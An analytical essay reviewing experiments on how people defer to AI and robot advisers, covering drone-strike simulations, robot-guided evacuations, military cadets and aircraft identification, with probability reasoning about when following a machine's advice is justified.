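Many AI systems attach a confidence figure to each answer to help people decide when to rely on it. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that these figures also change how sure people are of their own judgement. They asked 270 people to predict from details such as age, education and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and stated an average confidence of 80.4%. Without its help, participants were right about 64% of the time.

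During the middle stage, participants' confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's, and it stayed closer in the last stage, when they worked without the AI. Their accuracy did not change. More accurate participants were slightly more confident in the first stage, but not in the later stages. Most participants were already more confident than their accuracy justified, though less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence made their calibration worse.

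Participants gave these ratings before they saw the AI's answer to each question, so they must have carried something over from earlier questions. Li and colleagues think people imitate the confidence of those around them, consciously or not, and do the same with a computer. The shift occurred even among participants who only watched the AI decide, which fits that account. But people may also have inferred from the AI's figures that the task was easier than they had thought. The effect of practice alone is unknown, because no group went through all three stages without an AI.

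Confident AI advice may do the most harm when it is wrong. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (2026), people who received wrong advice stated with high confidence were right 40.4% of the time, but their average confidence was 62.8%. People were almost exactly as confident after correct advice, when they were right 52.6% of the time. When the wrong advice was stated with low confidence, their average confidence was 55.9%. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so this comparison does not prove that the AI's stated confidence caused the difference.

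Feedback weakened the effect that Li and colleagues found. Among participants who learned after each question whether they had been right, confidence in the last stage was not reliably closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. The shift toward the AI's confidence persisted among participants who, like those in the drone simulation, received no feedback.

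## When is it a mistake to follow the machine?

When a person and a machine disagree, following the machine is a mistake if the person is more likely to be right. The robot in the drone simulation was no more accurate than a coin toss, so by this standard participants should have ignored it. But they did not know that, and if they mistakenly believed the robot was better at the task than they were, it was sensible to defer to it.

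### Rating an adviser and using the rating

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2006) separates the question of how good an adviser is from the question of what to do with the advice given that rating. A person can get the first wrong and the second right. Elga notes that evidence can mislead, so someone may reasonably think a wise adviser is foolish and be reasonable in acting on that opinion. Presumably someone may also have good grounds for thinking a useless adviser is wise.

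Experiments on AI advice often fail to separate the two questions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects to the common practice of counting every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, because it can lead to contradictory verdicts on the same people. People who do better with an AI than alone, but worse than the AI would have done by itself, seem to have relied on it too little. Yet most of their errors may have come from accepting wrong advice, which would suggest that they relied on it too much.

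Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and a machine 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the person can't tell which of their own answers are doubtful, they do best by always following the machine. In about one disagreement in five, they will give up a right answer for a wrong one. A researcher who looked only at those cases would call the person over-reliant, even though following the machine less often would have led to more errors.

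### The rule for switching

Suppose now that a target is equally likely to be an enemy or a civilian. A person identifies such targets correctly with probability *p* and a machine with probability *q*, and their errors are again unrelated. A disagreement can come about in two ways. Either the person is right and the machine is wrong, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *q*), or the person is wrong and the machine is right, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)*q*. So:

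chance that the person is right after a disagreement = *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

Switching makes a person more likely to be right if (1 − *p*)*q* is greater than *p*(1 − *q*). This expands to *q* − *pq* > *p* − *pq*, so a person should switch only if *q* is greater than *p*.

Take someone who is right 70% of the time, about as often as the students were. If the machine is right half the time, the two will disagree in 50 trials out of 100, and the person will be right in 35 of those. The person's first answer is still 70% likely to be right, so the machine's disagreement should make no difference. If the machine is right 80% of the time, they will disagree in 38 trials, and the person will be right in only 14 of them, or 37%.

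Someone who believes a machine that guesses at random is 80% accurate will therefore switch to its answer, expecting to be right 63% of the time, but will be right only 30% of the time. This large loss comes entirely from overestimating *q*, the machine's accuracy.

The participants in the drone simulation seem to have had a belief of this kind, since they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. People with a more extreme belief took part in an experiment described in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*. Half of them looked at the results of a scan and said which of several people was a terrorist, and practically nobody chose the person labelled C. The other half also heard that an AI had picked out C, and 35% of them chose C. When the experimenters asked why, they said that they trusted AI and believed it did not make mistakes. If *q* is 1, a person who disagrees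 with the machine has no chance of being right, so anyone who really believed this had to give way. (They gave their reasons afterwards, though, and may have been justifying a choice they had made on other grounds.)

Beliefs about the adviser may not explain all deference. The confidence ratings in *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness* suggest that advice may have some influence that doesn't depend on how people rate its source. A person who deferred because of that influence would be using advice badly.

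### Could participants have worked out that the robot was guessing?

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might reasonably have disregarded a robot that disagreed with them half the time, "perhaps inferring (correctly)" that it was faulty. Participants got no feedback, so the rate of disagreement was almost the only evidence they had about the robot's skill. The robot had also warned them that it could be wrong, but even a machine that was right 95% of the time could be wrong.

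The rate of disagreement was weak evidence too. A machine that guesses will disagree with anyone half the time. But a machine that is right 80% of the time will also disagree fairly often with a person who is right 70% of the time, because both of them make mistakes. The rate is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*, which comes to 38%, or between four and five disagreements in twelve trials. Participants saw six. The ratio of the two likelihoods is:

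0.5¹² / (0.38⁶ × 0.62⁶) ≈ 1.4

Six disagreements were only about 1.4 times as likely with a robot that was guessing as with a good one. Someone who began the simulation 80% sure that the robot was the good kind should therefore have finished it 74% sure. At the same rate of disagreement, it would have taken about 100 trials for the disagreements to favour guessing by 20 to 1.

Even this assumes that participants knew how accurate they were. Someone who thought they were right only 60% of the time would expect the good machine to disagree in 44% of trials, which shrinks the evidence to 1.1 to 1. People who think they are guessing should expect a machine to disagree half the time, however good it is. If errors are unrelated, a long-run disagreement rate of one half means at least one of the two is guessing, but it can't show which. Participants who felt unsure of what they had seen had some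 reason to suspect themselves.

Elga makes a related point about two friends who consider each other equally good judges of horse races. They watch the same races and often disagree about which horse won. If one of them assumed each time that the other was probably wrong, that friend would come to believe they were the better judge without having checked a single result. Elga calls this absurd, and thinks it no more legitimate to assume each time that the other friend was right. A participant who repeatedly deferred to the robot, and then concluded from this that the robot must be good, would be using the same circular reasoning.

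Some philosophers think it matters more who was right. Elga calls this the right-reasons view and finds it in Thomas Kelly's work. On this view, someone who has judged the evidence correctly may keep that judgement even when an equally good judge disagrees. Students who remembered the right symbol would then have been entitled to keep their answers. But a false memory of a checkmark can feel much like a true one, so this view would not have helped participants decide what to do.

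People learn something about an adviser's accuracy from how often it agrees with them, but they learn slowly. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, asked people which of two boxes contained more dots. Two computerised advisers helped them, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%, and participants got no feedback. Participants were right about 71% of the time. At that rate, the better adviser should agree with them in 62.6% of trials and the worse one in 54.2%. After 60 trials with each, participants could choose whose advice to see, and they chose the better adviser 57% of the time. In a history quiz with only 15 trials per adviser, they showed no reliable preference for the better one. A separate group, told the right answer after each quiz question, chose the better adviser 67% of the time. The drone participants had twelve trials, no feedback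 and no second robot for comparison.

With more advisers, one can work out who is guessing without knowing the right answers. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) prove in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* that their methods can do this for classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) under standard assumptions about independence. Roughly, three advisers form three pairs, and the three rates of agreement are enough to solve for the three advisers' accuracies. One person and one robot have only one rate of agreement between them, which is not enough to solve for two accuracies.

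### When to fire

The rule for switching treats both kinds of error as equally bad. That suits the question of which symbol was on a photograph, but not the decision to fire a missile. Let *C* be the cost of killing civilians, *E* the cost of sparing enemies and *P* the probability that the target is an enemy. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *P*)*C*, and withdrawing has an expected cost of *PE*. Firing is the better choice only if:

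*P* > *C* / (*C* + *E*)

If killing a civilian is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, this threshold is 80%. The table gives *P* for a person who is right 70% of the time.

| First answer | Robot's answer | Chance of an enemy if the robot is right 50% of the time | Chance of an enemy if the robot is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Civilian | 70% | 37% |
| Civilian | Enemy | 30% | 63% |
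| Enemy | Enemy | 70% | 90% |
| Civilian | Civilian | 30% | 10% |

A person who fires only when the chance of an enemy is at least 80% will hold fire whenever they and the robot disagree, whichever of the two accuracies they believe. Overrating the robot changes the decision only when both answer "enemy". Someone who thinks the robot is right 80% of the time will then put the chance of an enemy at 90% and fire, but the real chance is 70%, which is below the 80% required.

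Strikes are harder to excuse when the participant had first called the target civilian and the robot then called it an enemy. With a threshold of 80% confidence that the target is an enemy, these strikes make sense only if the participant believes the robot is right more than 90% of the time.

However, the experimenters' warning that enemies left alive would kill civilians raises *E* and so lowers the threshold. If sparing an enemy is as bad as killing civilians, the threshold falls to 50%, and people should fire whenever they think the target is more likely to be an enemy than a civilian. At a threshold of 60%, someone who thought the robot was right 80% of the time would fire on a target they had first called civilian if the robot called it an enemy, because the chance of an enemy would seem to them to be 63%.

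The experimenters did not give numbers for how much each of the two errors counted, so participants had to supply their own. It is therefore impossible to tell which strikes were unreasonable given what each participant believed and valued. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, recommend telling participants how much each kind of error counts. In one version of their example, an imaginary study of booking flights, the rewards and penalties make it best to book only when the chance of a delay is below about 36%. Without such figures, participants will guess at different goals, and their answers cannot be compared.

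### Shared errors, varying confidence and a good introduction

These calculations assume that the person's errors and the machine's are unrelated. They were unrelated in the simulation, because the robot was right half the time whether or not the participant was. But participants couldn't know this, and two observers of the same photograph might well make the same mistake.

The rule for switching still holds despite this objection. If *q* is greater than *p*, the machine is more likely to be right in a disagreement, however the errors overlap. But the overlap affects how often the two disagree and how often the person is right when they do. Suppose a person is right in 70% of trials, a machine in 80%, and both in 65%, rather than the 56% expected if their errors were unrelated. They will then disagree in only 20% of trials, and the person will be right in a quarter of those.

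Shared errors would also have made it easier to detect that the robot was guessing. If a good machine should disagree in only 20% of trials, six disagreements in twelve are about 15 times as likely from a guessing machine as from a good one. So participants who expected the robot to misjudge the same photographs as they did had decent grounds for suspicion. Those who expected it to misjudge different photographs had fewer grounds, or none, because a good machine whose mistakes never coincided with the person's would disagree in 50% of trials, just as a guessing machine does.

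People are also surer of some answers than of others, so *p* should be the chance of being right on the trial in question. Elga allows for this by making the right response depend on the circumstances of the disagreement. In an example he takes from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends split the bill for a modest dinner. One gets $28 and the other $280, and the first can reasonably dismiss the second's answer even if they are usually equally good at sums. Similarly, someone who thinks the robot is right 80% of the time should keep any answer they are more than 80% sure of and give up the rest. Participants did something like this, since those who kept their answers had been more confident to begin with.

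By the earlier estimates, about 66% of the answers the students gave up had been right, so they weren't just guessing on those trials. If they had been, following a coin toss would not have made them less accurate. They may have underrated their own memory as well as overrating the robot.

The assumption that enemies and civilians are equally common fitted the simulation but could be badly wrong elsewhere. If only one building in ten held enemies, a person who was right 70% of the time and a machine that was right 80% of the time would be correct in about 51% of the cases that both labelled "enemy".

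It also matters why participants thought well of the robot. Researchers don't usually supply a useless assistant, so a participant who believed the robot was built for the task had a respectable reason to start with a high *q*. One could object that nobody should let an unproven machine overrule them about whether to kill. That seems right for strikes on targets that participants had first called civilian. It is a less persuasive reason for participants to keep their own identifications, because they had no proof of their own accuracy either.

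### Which uses of "overtrust" survive

Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, defines overtrust in a driver assistance system as wrongly concluding that the system is trustworthy, and overreliance as wrongly choosing to rely on it as a result. Overtrust need not lead to overreliance. A driver may trust an automatic emergency brake too much but still watch the road, because relying entirely on the brake would risk the driver's life for no benefit.

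The drone participants overtrusted the robot in Inagaki's sense, since on average they rated it close to "good" at a task in which it was guessing. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the chance that a person follows an AI when the two disagree, and they compare it with what a rational person would do if they knew how accurate both were. Such a person would almost never have followed the robot in the drone task. The participants followed it 58.3% of the time, so they also relied on it too much by this standard. Both descriptions are fair, and neither implies that the participants reasoned badly.

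It is harder to show that participants were biased or irrational. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can call decisions biased only if participants had enough information to identify the best response. Of the 39 studies they examined that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions with AI advice, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. The drone experiments do not meet it, because participants didn't know how accurate the robot was or how heavily to weigh each of the two errors. As a result, Holbrook and colleagues can't distinguish participants who started with a false belief about the robot from those who combined its advice badly with their own judgement.

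Holbrook and colleagues describe their participants as "dramatically disposed to overtrust" unreliable AI. That is accurate if it means that people readily assume an untested machine is skilled when someone introduces it as a competent partner. The experiments did not test whether people keep deferring once they know that a machine is guessing, so the phrase would be an overstatement if it covered that too.

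## Does it matter whether the adviser looks human, or is human?

In the drone simulation, participants deferred to a robot about as often whether it stood in the room, appeared on a screen or was a plain box. Appearance seems to matter more in simulated emergencies, where people decide whether to follow a robot out of a building. Few studies compare machine advisers with human ones. In a field study of US military cadets, almost the same share changed their minds after advice from a robot as after advice from a person.

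### A robot in the room

Holbrook and colleagues expected a physical robot to influence people more than a projected one. In an earlier experiment they cite, people were more willing to throw books in the trash at a robot's suggestion when it was physically present than when it was on a screen. In their own test, they randomly assigned 66 students to the life-sized robot and 69 to its projection, which had the same height, voice and gestures.

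The students rated the physical robot slightly more intelligent than the other version (4.09 out of 5, against 3.86) and slightly more alive (3.29 against 2.98). But they didn't reverse their identifications or strike decisions reliably more often when the physical robot disagreed with them, and their confidence changed in much the same way with both versions.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Judging by the published regression, the results are compatible with anything from about 7 percentage points fewer reversals with the physical robot to about 17 points more. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that both versions were so humanlike that physical presence added little, which is why they varied the robot's appearance and behaviour in their online experiment.

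### A face, a voice or a text box

Besides the humanoid and the machine with the text box, the online experiment included a motionless, talking box with cameras. It looked identical to the text-box machine but had the humanoid's voice and gave the same replies as the humanoid to participants' choices.

| | Talking humanoid | Talking box | Box answering by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 146 | 139 | 138 |
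| Identifications reversed after it disagreed | 67.9% | 68.9% | 65.1% |
| How humanlike participants rated it (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.54 | 2.30 |
| How alive participants rated it (1 to 5) | 3.08 | 3.08 | 2.78 |

Participants reversed their decisions about 65% of the time when the text box disagreed with them, and 2.8 percentage points more often when the humanoid did. Each participant faced six disagreements, so the difference amounts to one extra reversal for every six people. Holbrook and colleagues call the effect small but argue that it deserves attention if armed forces use such systems on a large scale.

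The difference may be due to chance. If every disagreement were an independent observation, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 2.8 points about one time in five, and a gap as large as the talking box's 3.8 points about one time in ten. But answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the true uncertainty is greater.

Holbrook and colleagues report a statistically significant effect, but it concerns how the gap between reversals after disagreement and reversals after agreement varied from robot to robot, not reversals after disagreement alone. People almost never reversed after agreement, so a few stray answers there could affect the result. The coefficients suggest that participants with the text box reversed after agreement two or three times as often as those with the talking robots, perhaps because text is easier to misread than speech is to mishear. The terms in the same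 regression that appear to compare the robots after disagreement alone are not significant (*p* = 0.33 for the humanoid and 0.24 for the talking box).

There is somewhat better evidence that speech affected decisions to fire. After a disagreement, the odds that participants would go against their first identification were about 1.4 times as high with either talking robot as with the text box, a gap of perhaps five to seven percentage points. Both comparisons are barely significant (*p* = 0.048 and 0.044). The extra influence may have come from the talking robots' second objection, which the text-box machine never made, and a second line of text might have had the same effect.

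The talking box did as well as the humanoid, which also had a face and gestures, so Holbrook and colleagues credit responsive speech more than a human shape. Participants also rated the two equally alive and almost equally humanlike.

However, all three robots explained the task aloud before it began, and on average participants rated even the text box only about 0.3 points less humanlike than the humanoid. The experiment therefore compared three fairly similar characters and did not include ordinary software with no voice or body, which is closer to what a military analyst would use.

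A human shape may also matter more when the work is social. Holbrook and colleagues think people judge whether a machine seems suited to the task, and a box with cameras seems well suited to classifying photographs. In a caregiving study reported by The Debrief, participants trusted a non-humanoid robot less than a humanoid one at every task, including protecting private information, which takes no physical skill. They also saw it as less intelligent, less likable and less alive.

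People who can see a robot's mistakes may lose trust in it faster if it is expressive. George Mason University describes an experiment in which participants found an expressive robot more engaging than a motionless one, but their trust in it fell further and faster once it began to behave badly. Participants in the drone experiment never learned which of the robot's answers were wrong, so they could not lose trust in it this way.

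### Following a robot out of a building

Much of the concern about overtrust in robots goes back to a mock fire in 2016, which Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led volunteers to a conference room. For some of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

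Everyone in the main experiment of *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* followed the robot. Only 13 of them had seen it perform badly, but if 60% of people would follow a robot that had made mistakes, the chance of all 13 following it would be about one in 800. The researchers tested more obvious failures on other volunteers, bringing the total to 42 participants. Some of these volunteers followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. People began to question its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

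These results surprised the researchers because people in their earlier computer simulations had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. Later online experiments also found much lower rates. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes one in which a robot guided participants to a virtual meeting room, with or without mistakes, and then offered to show them the way out of an emergency. Some participants also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction. In one version a single robot led the way to the exit, and in the other several robots stood at junctions and pointed.

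| What participants had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and a crowd going the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

The robot's behaviour and the crowd changed these rates far more than appearance changed the reversal rates in the drone simulation. The robot's message also made a large difference. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) started from the hardest case, in which the robot had made a mistake and the crowd was going the other way. They added one sentence to the robot's display and tested each version on about 60 people.

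About 12% of people followed the robot when it displayed no message. The figure was 22% when it asked people to follow it, 25% when it added "because I am a robot", 32% when it called itself an emergency robot, and 44% when it said that it knew the closest exit. The first two increases could be due to chance. The last message gave people a relevant reason but no evidence that it was true, and both exits were equally far away. A longer explanation did no better than a short one and delayed people's escape by about seven seconds.

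It is not clear why people are more obedient in a real building. In a more recent experiment, also in a real building, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during what participants thought was another study (*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*). About 95% of participants followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people who feel in danger depend more on the robot and may also give it some of the responsibility for the decision. The Georgia Tech researchers thought their robot had become an authority figure to people who had little time to think.

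An emergency on a screen may not be convincing. Wagner says physical experiments have only sometimes confirmed his laboratory's simulations. Virtual reality seems to come closer. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a virtual copy of an evacuation the researchers had earlier staged in a real building. People's choice of exit, the time they took to leave and their trust in the robot closely matched those in the original.

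The virtual-reality work of Holbrook and Wagner is more informative here than an ordinary online simulation. In their simulated campus shooting, Holbrook and colleagues took care that participants knew they could leave the robot. Participants were told they were free to roam, had two minutes to explore, and were later told they could use any visible exit. So anyone who followed the robot towards the gunman could not have assumed that the simulation required them to.

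UC Merced's *How I AI* summarises findings from Holbrook's virtual-reality laboratory. In one study, more than half of the participants delayed their escape because a robot told them to stay. People were also significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones. The article gives no sample sizes or rates for either kind of robot, so we cannot tell whether appearance had a larger effect than in the drone simulation. If it did, one possible reason is that people fleeing a gunman want a companion or a leader, while people trying to remember a symbol want an adviser with a good memory.

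Designers disagree about what to do with a robot that people readily obey. Wagner argues that an evacuation robot should look and act like an authority, because people often ignore alarms. In the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. But such a robot will be just as persuasive when it is wrong. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) gives overtrust as one reason for designing robots that stay out of evacuees' way and leave the guiding to others.

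### Machines in particular, or any adviser?

The mock fire experiment did not include a human guide for comparison. Perhaps everyone would also have followed a person in a fire warden's vest who had got lost a few minutes earlier. In that case, we would learn about obedience in emergencies from the experiment, but very little about robots.

In the online evacuations, participants could follow either a robot or a crowd of animated human figures. When the robot had made a mistake and gave no explanation, 78% of participants ran with the crowd and 12% followed the robot. When the robot said that it knew the closest exit, almost equal numbers followed each. This counts against the idea that people always trust a machine's judgement over that of other humans. But the comparison was uneven, because the crowd had made no mistakes and many people running the same way are better evidence than one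 robot.

The cadet study, *Robots in the moral loop*, compared one human adviser with one robot. It followed 62 US military cadets, with an average age of 19, through three months of a course in military strategy. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to the robot and 21 to the person. Both advisers did the same jobs in a simulated command centre, such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

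At the end, the cadets faced a dilemma about an imaginary war, with five options. One would sacrifice all the soldiers to save all the civilians, killing 6 million people. Another would sacrifice all the civilians to save all the soldiers, killing 4 million. The other three divided the deaths between the two groups. After each cadet chose, their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians, and the cadet chose again. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and the cadet made a final choice.

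| | Robot adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 41 | 21 |
| Changed their choice after the first advice | 20 (48.8%) | 10 (47.6%) |
| Of those, changed again after the opposite advice | 18 (90%) | 10 (100%) |

The researchers conclude that robots can influence moral decisions about as much as humans can. The two rates are close, but with so few cadets the true difference could plausibly be 25 percentage points in either direction. The researchers planned to test whether the two advisers' effects were similar enough to count as equivalent, but the article reports no result.

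The first recommendation had almost no lasting effect. Of the 30 cadets who changed their choice after it, 16 later returned to their original choice. The researchers describe the other 14 as having taken on some of the new advice. But among all 62 cadets, 19 finished more protective of civilians than they began, which was the direction of the second recommendation, and only one finished less protective. Every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order, and most had leaned towards protecting civilians from the start, so it is unclear whether they were following the latest advice or accepting advice that suited them.

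Some cadets with a robot adviser said they distrusted it on moral questions. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote, and another objected that a program cannot know what is morally correct. Cadets with a human adviser didn't question whether the adviser was capable of moral reasoning, though one called him an idiot. The robot's advice still changed as large a share of choices as the human's did.

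This doesn't show that individual cadets obeyed a machine they distrusted. The article doesn't link each cadet's comments to their choices, so the cadets who objected may often have been the ones who kept their first choice. The advice also gave a reason, that fewer people would die, and cadets could have accepted it without trusting the adviser. About half of the cadets with a robot adviser cited the total number of deaths when they explained their second choice. Few cadets in either group said they were simply doing what the adviser wanted.

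The advice was also in writing, so the cadets did not have to look at the robot or the person and disagree. One cadet with a human adviser could not remember who the adviser was. After three months of working together, the cadets may have cared less at that moment about whether the adviser was a person or a robot than about the words on the page. Spoken advice could have produced a larger difference between the human and robot advisers.

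Other research cited in the article suggests that people judge an adviser's skill separately from its morals, and may rate an AI as more capable than a human but still consider the human more morally trustworthy. If so, people should prefer an AI for recalling which symbol was on a photograph and a human for deciding whose lives to sacrifice. The cadets showed no sign of preferring a human for the moral decision, although the sample was too small to rule that preference out.

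The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study cannot show whether any cadet relied on the advice too much. A cadet who moved towards saving the most lives may have been misled, or may have reconsidered a hasty choice and improved on it. To compare over-reliance on machines with over-reliance on people, researchers need a task with right answers, like the one in the aircraft-identification experiments, where some participants heard from a human analyst.

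## Do people defer less when they can check the answer or have military training?

People seem to defer less when they can look at the evidence for themselves, although no experiment has isolated the effect. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, accepted an AI's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of the same age. It is unclear whether their training was the reason, because the cadets were also much better at the task and took the test three years after the civilians.

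### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults, split equally among Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. The instructions listed three features to look for: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Everyone began with five practice rounds, with no time limit and an unobstructed view of the aircraft, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

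Participants then completed ten real rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer. The researchers made the last five harder, sometimes by hiding one of the three features completely. After answering, participants usually heard from a team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, the team could not be reached and the first answer stood. The researchers described some team members as extensively tested and trained for the job and others as still in testing and training.

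The researchers decided at random whether the advice in each round would be right or wrong, so it was right about half the time, no matter who gave it or how well tested they supposedly were. The robot's advice in the drone simulation was also no better than chance.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. They did so most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still being tested, they changed their answer more often for the AI than for the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer a half-trained algorithm to a half-trained person. These results don't indicate that people always defer more to machines than to humans.

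### How much does checking help?

Participants who could see all three features could in principle work out the right answer, while those who couldn't sometimes had to guess. The harder rounds are therefore the closest this experiment comes to testing whether being able to check the answer matters. It seems to matter only a little, because people changed their answer only 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds after advice from an AI, and 4.1 points more often after advice from a human.

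One reason may be that most people could not do the task even when everything was visible, so hiding a feature would make little difference to them. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, and guessing would give an average of 2.5. The harder rounds also always came last, so the effect of difficulty can't be separated from any effect of tiredness or practice.

Participants who did well in practice were somewhat less likely to be swayed by an AI. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25% of the time after advice from an AI, compared with 18% of the time for those who got every round right. The best scorers changed their answer more often for a well-tested AI (about 20%) than for one still in testing (16%). But when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, people changed their answer about 24% of the time whatever their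 practice score.

The chance to check also affects how bad a mistake looks. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of high-stakes decisions, describes two ways people wrongly follow a machine. In weak automation bias, which looks more like negligence, they don't consult readily available contrary evidence. In strong automation bias, they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway.

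Participants in the drone simulation could not look at the photograph again, so they can hardly be blamed for not checking it. Someone who accepted wrong advice in an easy aircraft round might have failed to compare the aircraft with the guide, or might have compared them and deferred anyway. Horowitz and Kahn recorded only the answers, so their data do not show which happened.

### A little knowledge of AI

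Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how much people already knew about AI. They drew on research on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, those who knew a little to rely on it too much, and those who knew a lot to fall in between. To test this, they combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index from 0 to 1.

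Their statistical model matched the prediction. After advice from an AI, the chance of changing an answer was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% at the top.

The evidence for the fall at the highest scores is weaker than it looks. Judging by the published coefficients, the model predicts 16% for someone with a score of 1, but the highest score anyone achieved was about 0.9. For that person, the model predicts 19% or 20%, about the same as for someone who knows nothing. About three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31, so the curve at higher scores is based on relatively few people.

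The curve also shows how often people changed their answer, whether or not they were right to. In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn come closer to measuring judgement by comparing changes that corrected a mistake with changes that replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among people who had done badly when practising, corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% of these changes as AI background increased. This is better evidence than the curve that knowing about AI helps people decide when to listen to it.

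### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets, all taking a compulsory course on international relations. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers saw reasons why military training might increase or reduce deference to AI. Officers preparing for fast-moving battles might be tempted to hand decisions to a machine, but cadets also learn about military technology and its responsible use, and know they may one day depend on it.

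The cadets changed their answer in 14% of the rounds in which they received advice, and the civilians in 23%. Kahn and colleagues give the rates as 6.5% and 11.6% elsewhere in the article and do not explain the difference. The lower rates could count only changes towards the advice, but then participants must also have abandoned many answers that the adviser had just confirmed. By either count, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians.

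The cadets also deferred more to a well-tested adviser, changing 8.5% of their answers on the lower set of figures, against 4.6% for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. Neither factor made much difference to the civilians, who changed 11.7% of their answers for a well-tested adviser and 11.4% for one still in testing, and 12.1% for an AI and 11.1% for a human.

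Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, but the well-tested advisers in this experiment were right no more often than the others, so listening to them more could not have made the cadets more accurate. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, and would have responded the same way if it had been false.

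### What the percentages count

The most widely reported result is that cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. It covers only the easier rounds, in which participants had enough information to identify the aircraft. The percentages are almost certainly not shares of the trials in which the AI was wrong, though a reader would naturally assume they are.

The published percentages seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right or agreed with the participant. The 702 civilians played 3,510 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which gives about 1,580, close to the 1,592 trials on which the article bases its civilian percentage. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 519, and the article has 516.

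When Kahn and colleagues restricted their regression to trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates roughly doubled, to 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets. This supports the inference, because the AI was wrong about half the time.

Even in some of those trials, the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and had no right answer to give up. The article does not report how accurate first answers were in the easier rounds. If they were as accurate as during practice (52% for civilians and 77% for cadets), civilians gave up about 35% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and cadets about 11%.

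| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rounds in which the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rounds in which the AI was wrong and the first answer was right (rough estimate) | 35% | 11% |

The same problem affects the figures for algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that civilians rejected correct advice in 45.1% of trials and cadets in 44.4%. They conclude that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion.

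But if the AI was right in only half of the trials, about 796 for the civilians, the 718 rejections in the article would mean that civilians turned down 90% of its good advice. The count much more likely includes everyone who did not change their answer when the AI was right. Most of those people had probably already given the answer that the AI then confirmed.

If so, the comparison does not show that the cadets and civilians were equally averse to the AI. The cadets were probably right more often at the start, so more of their supposed rejections of the AI would have been agreements with it. They may have been less averse than the civilians, as the researchers had predicted.

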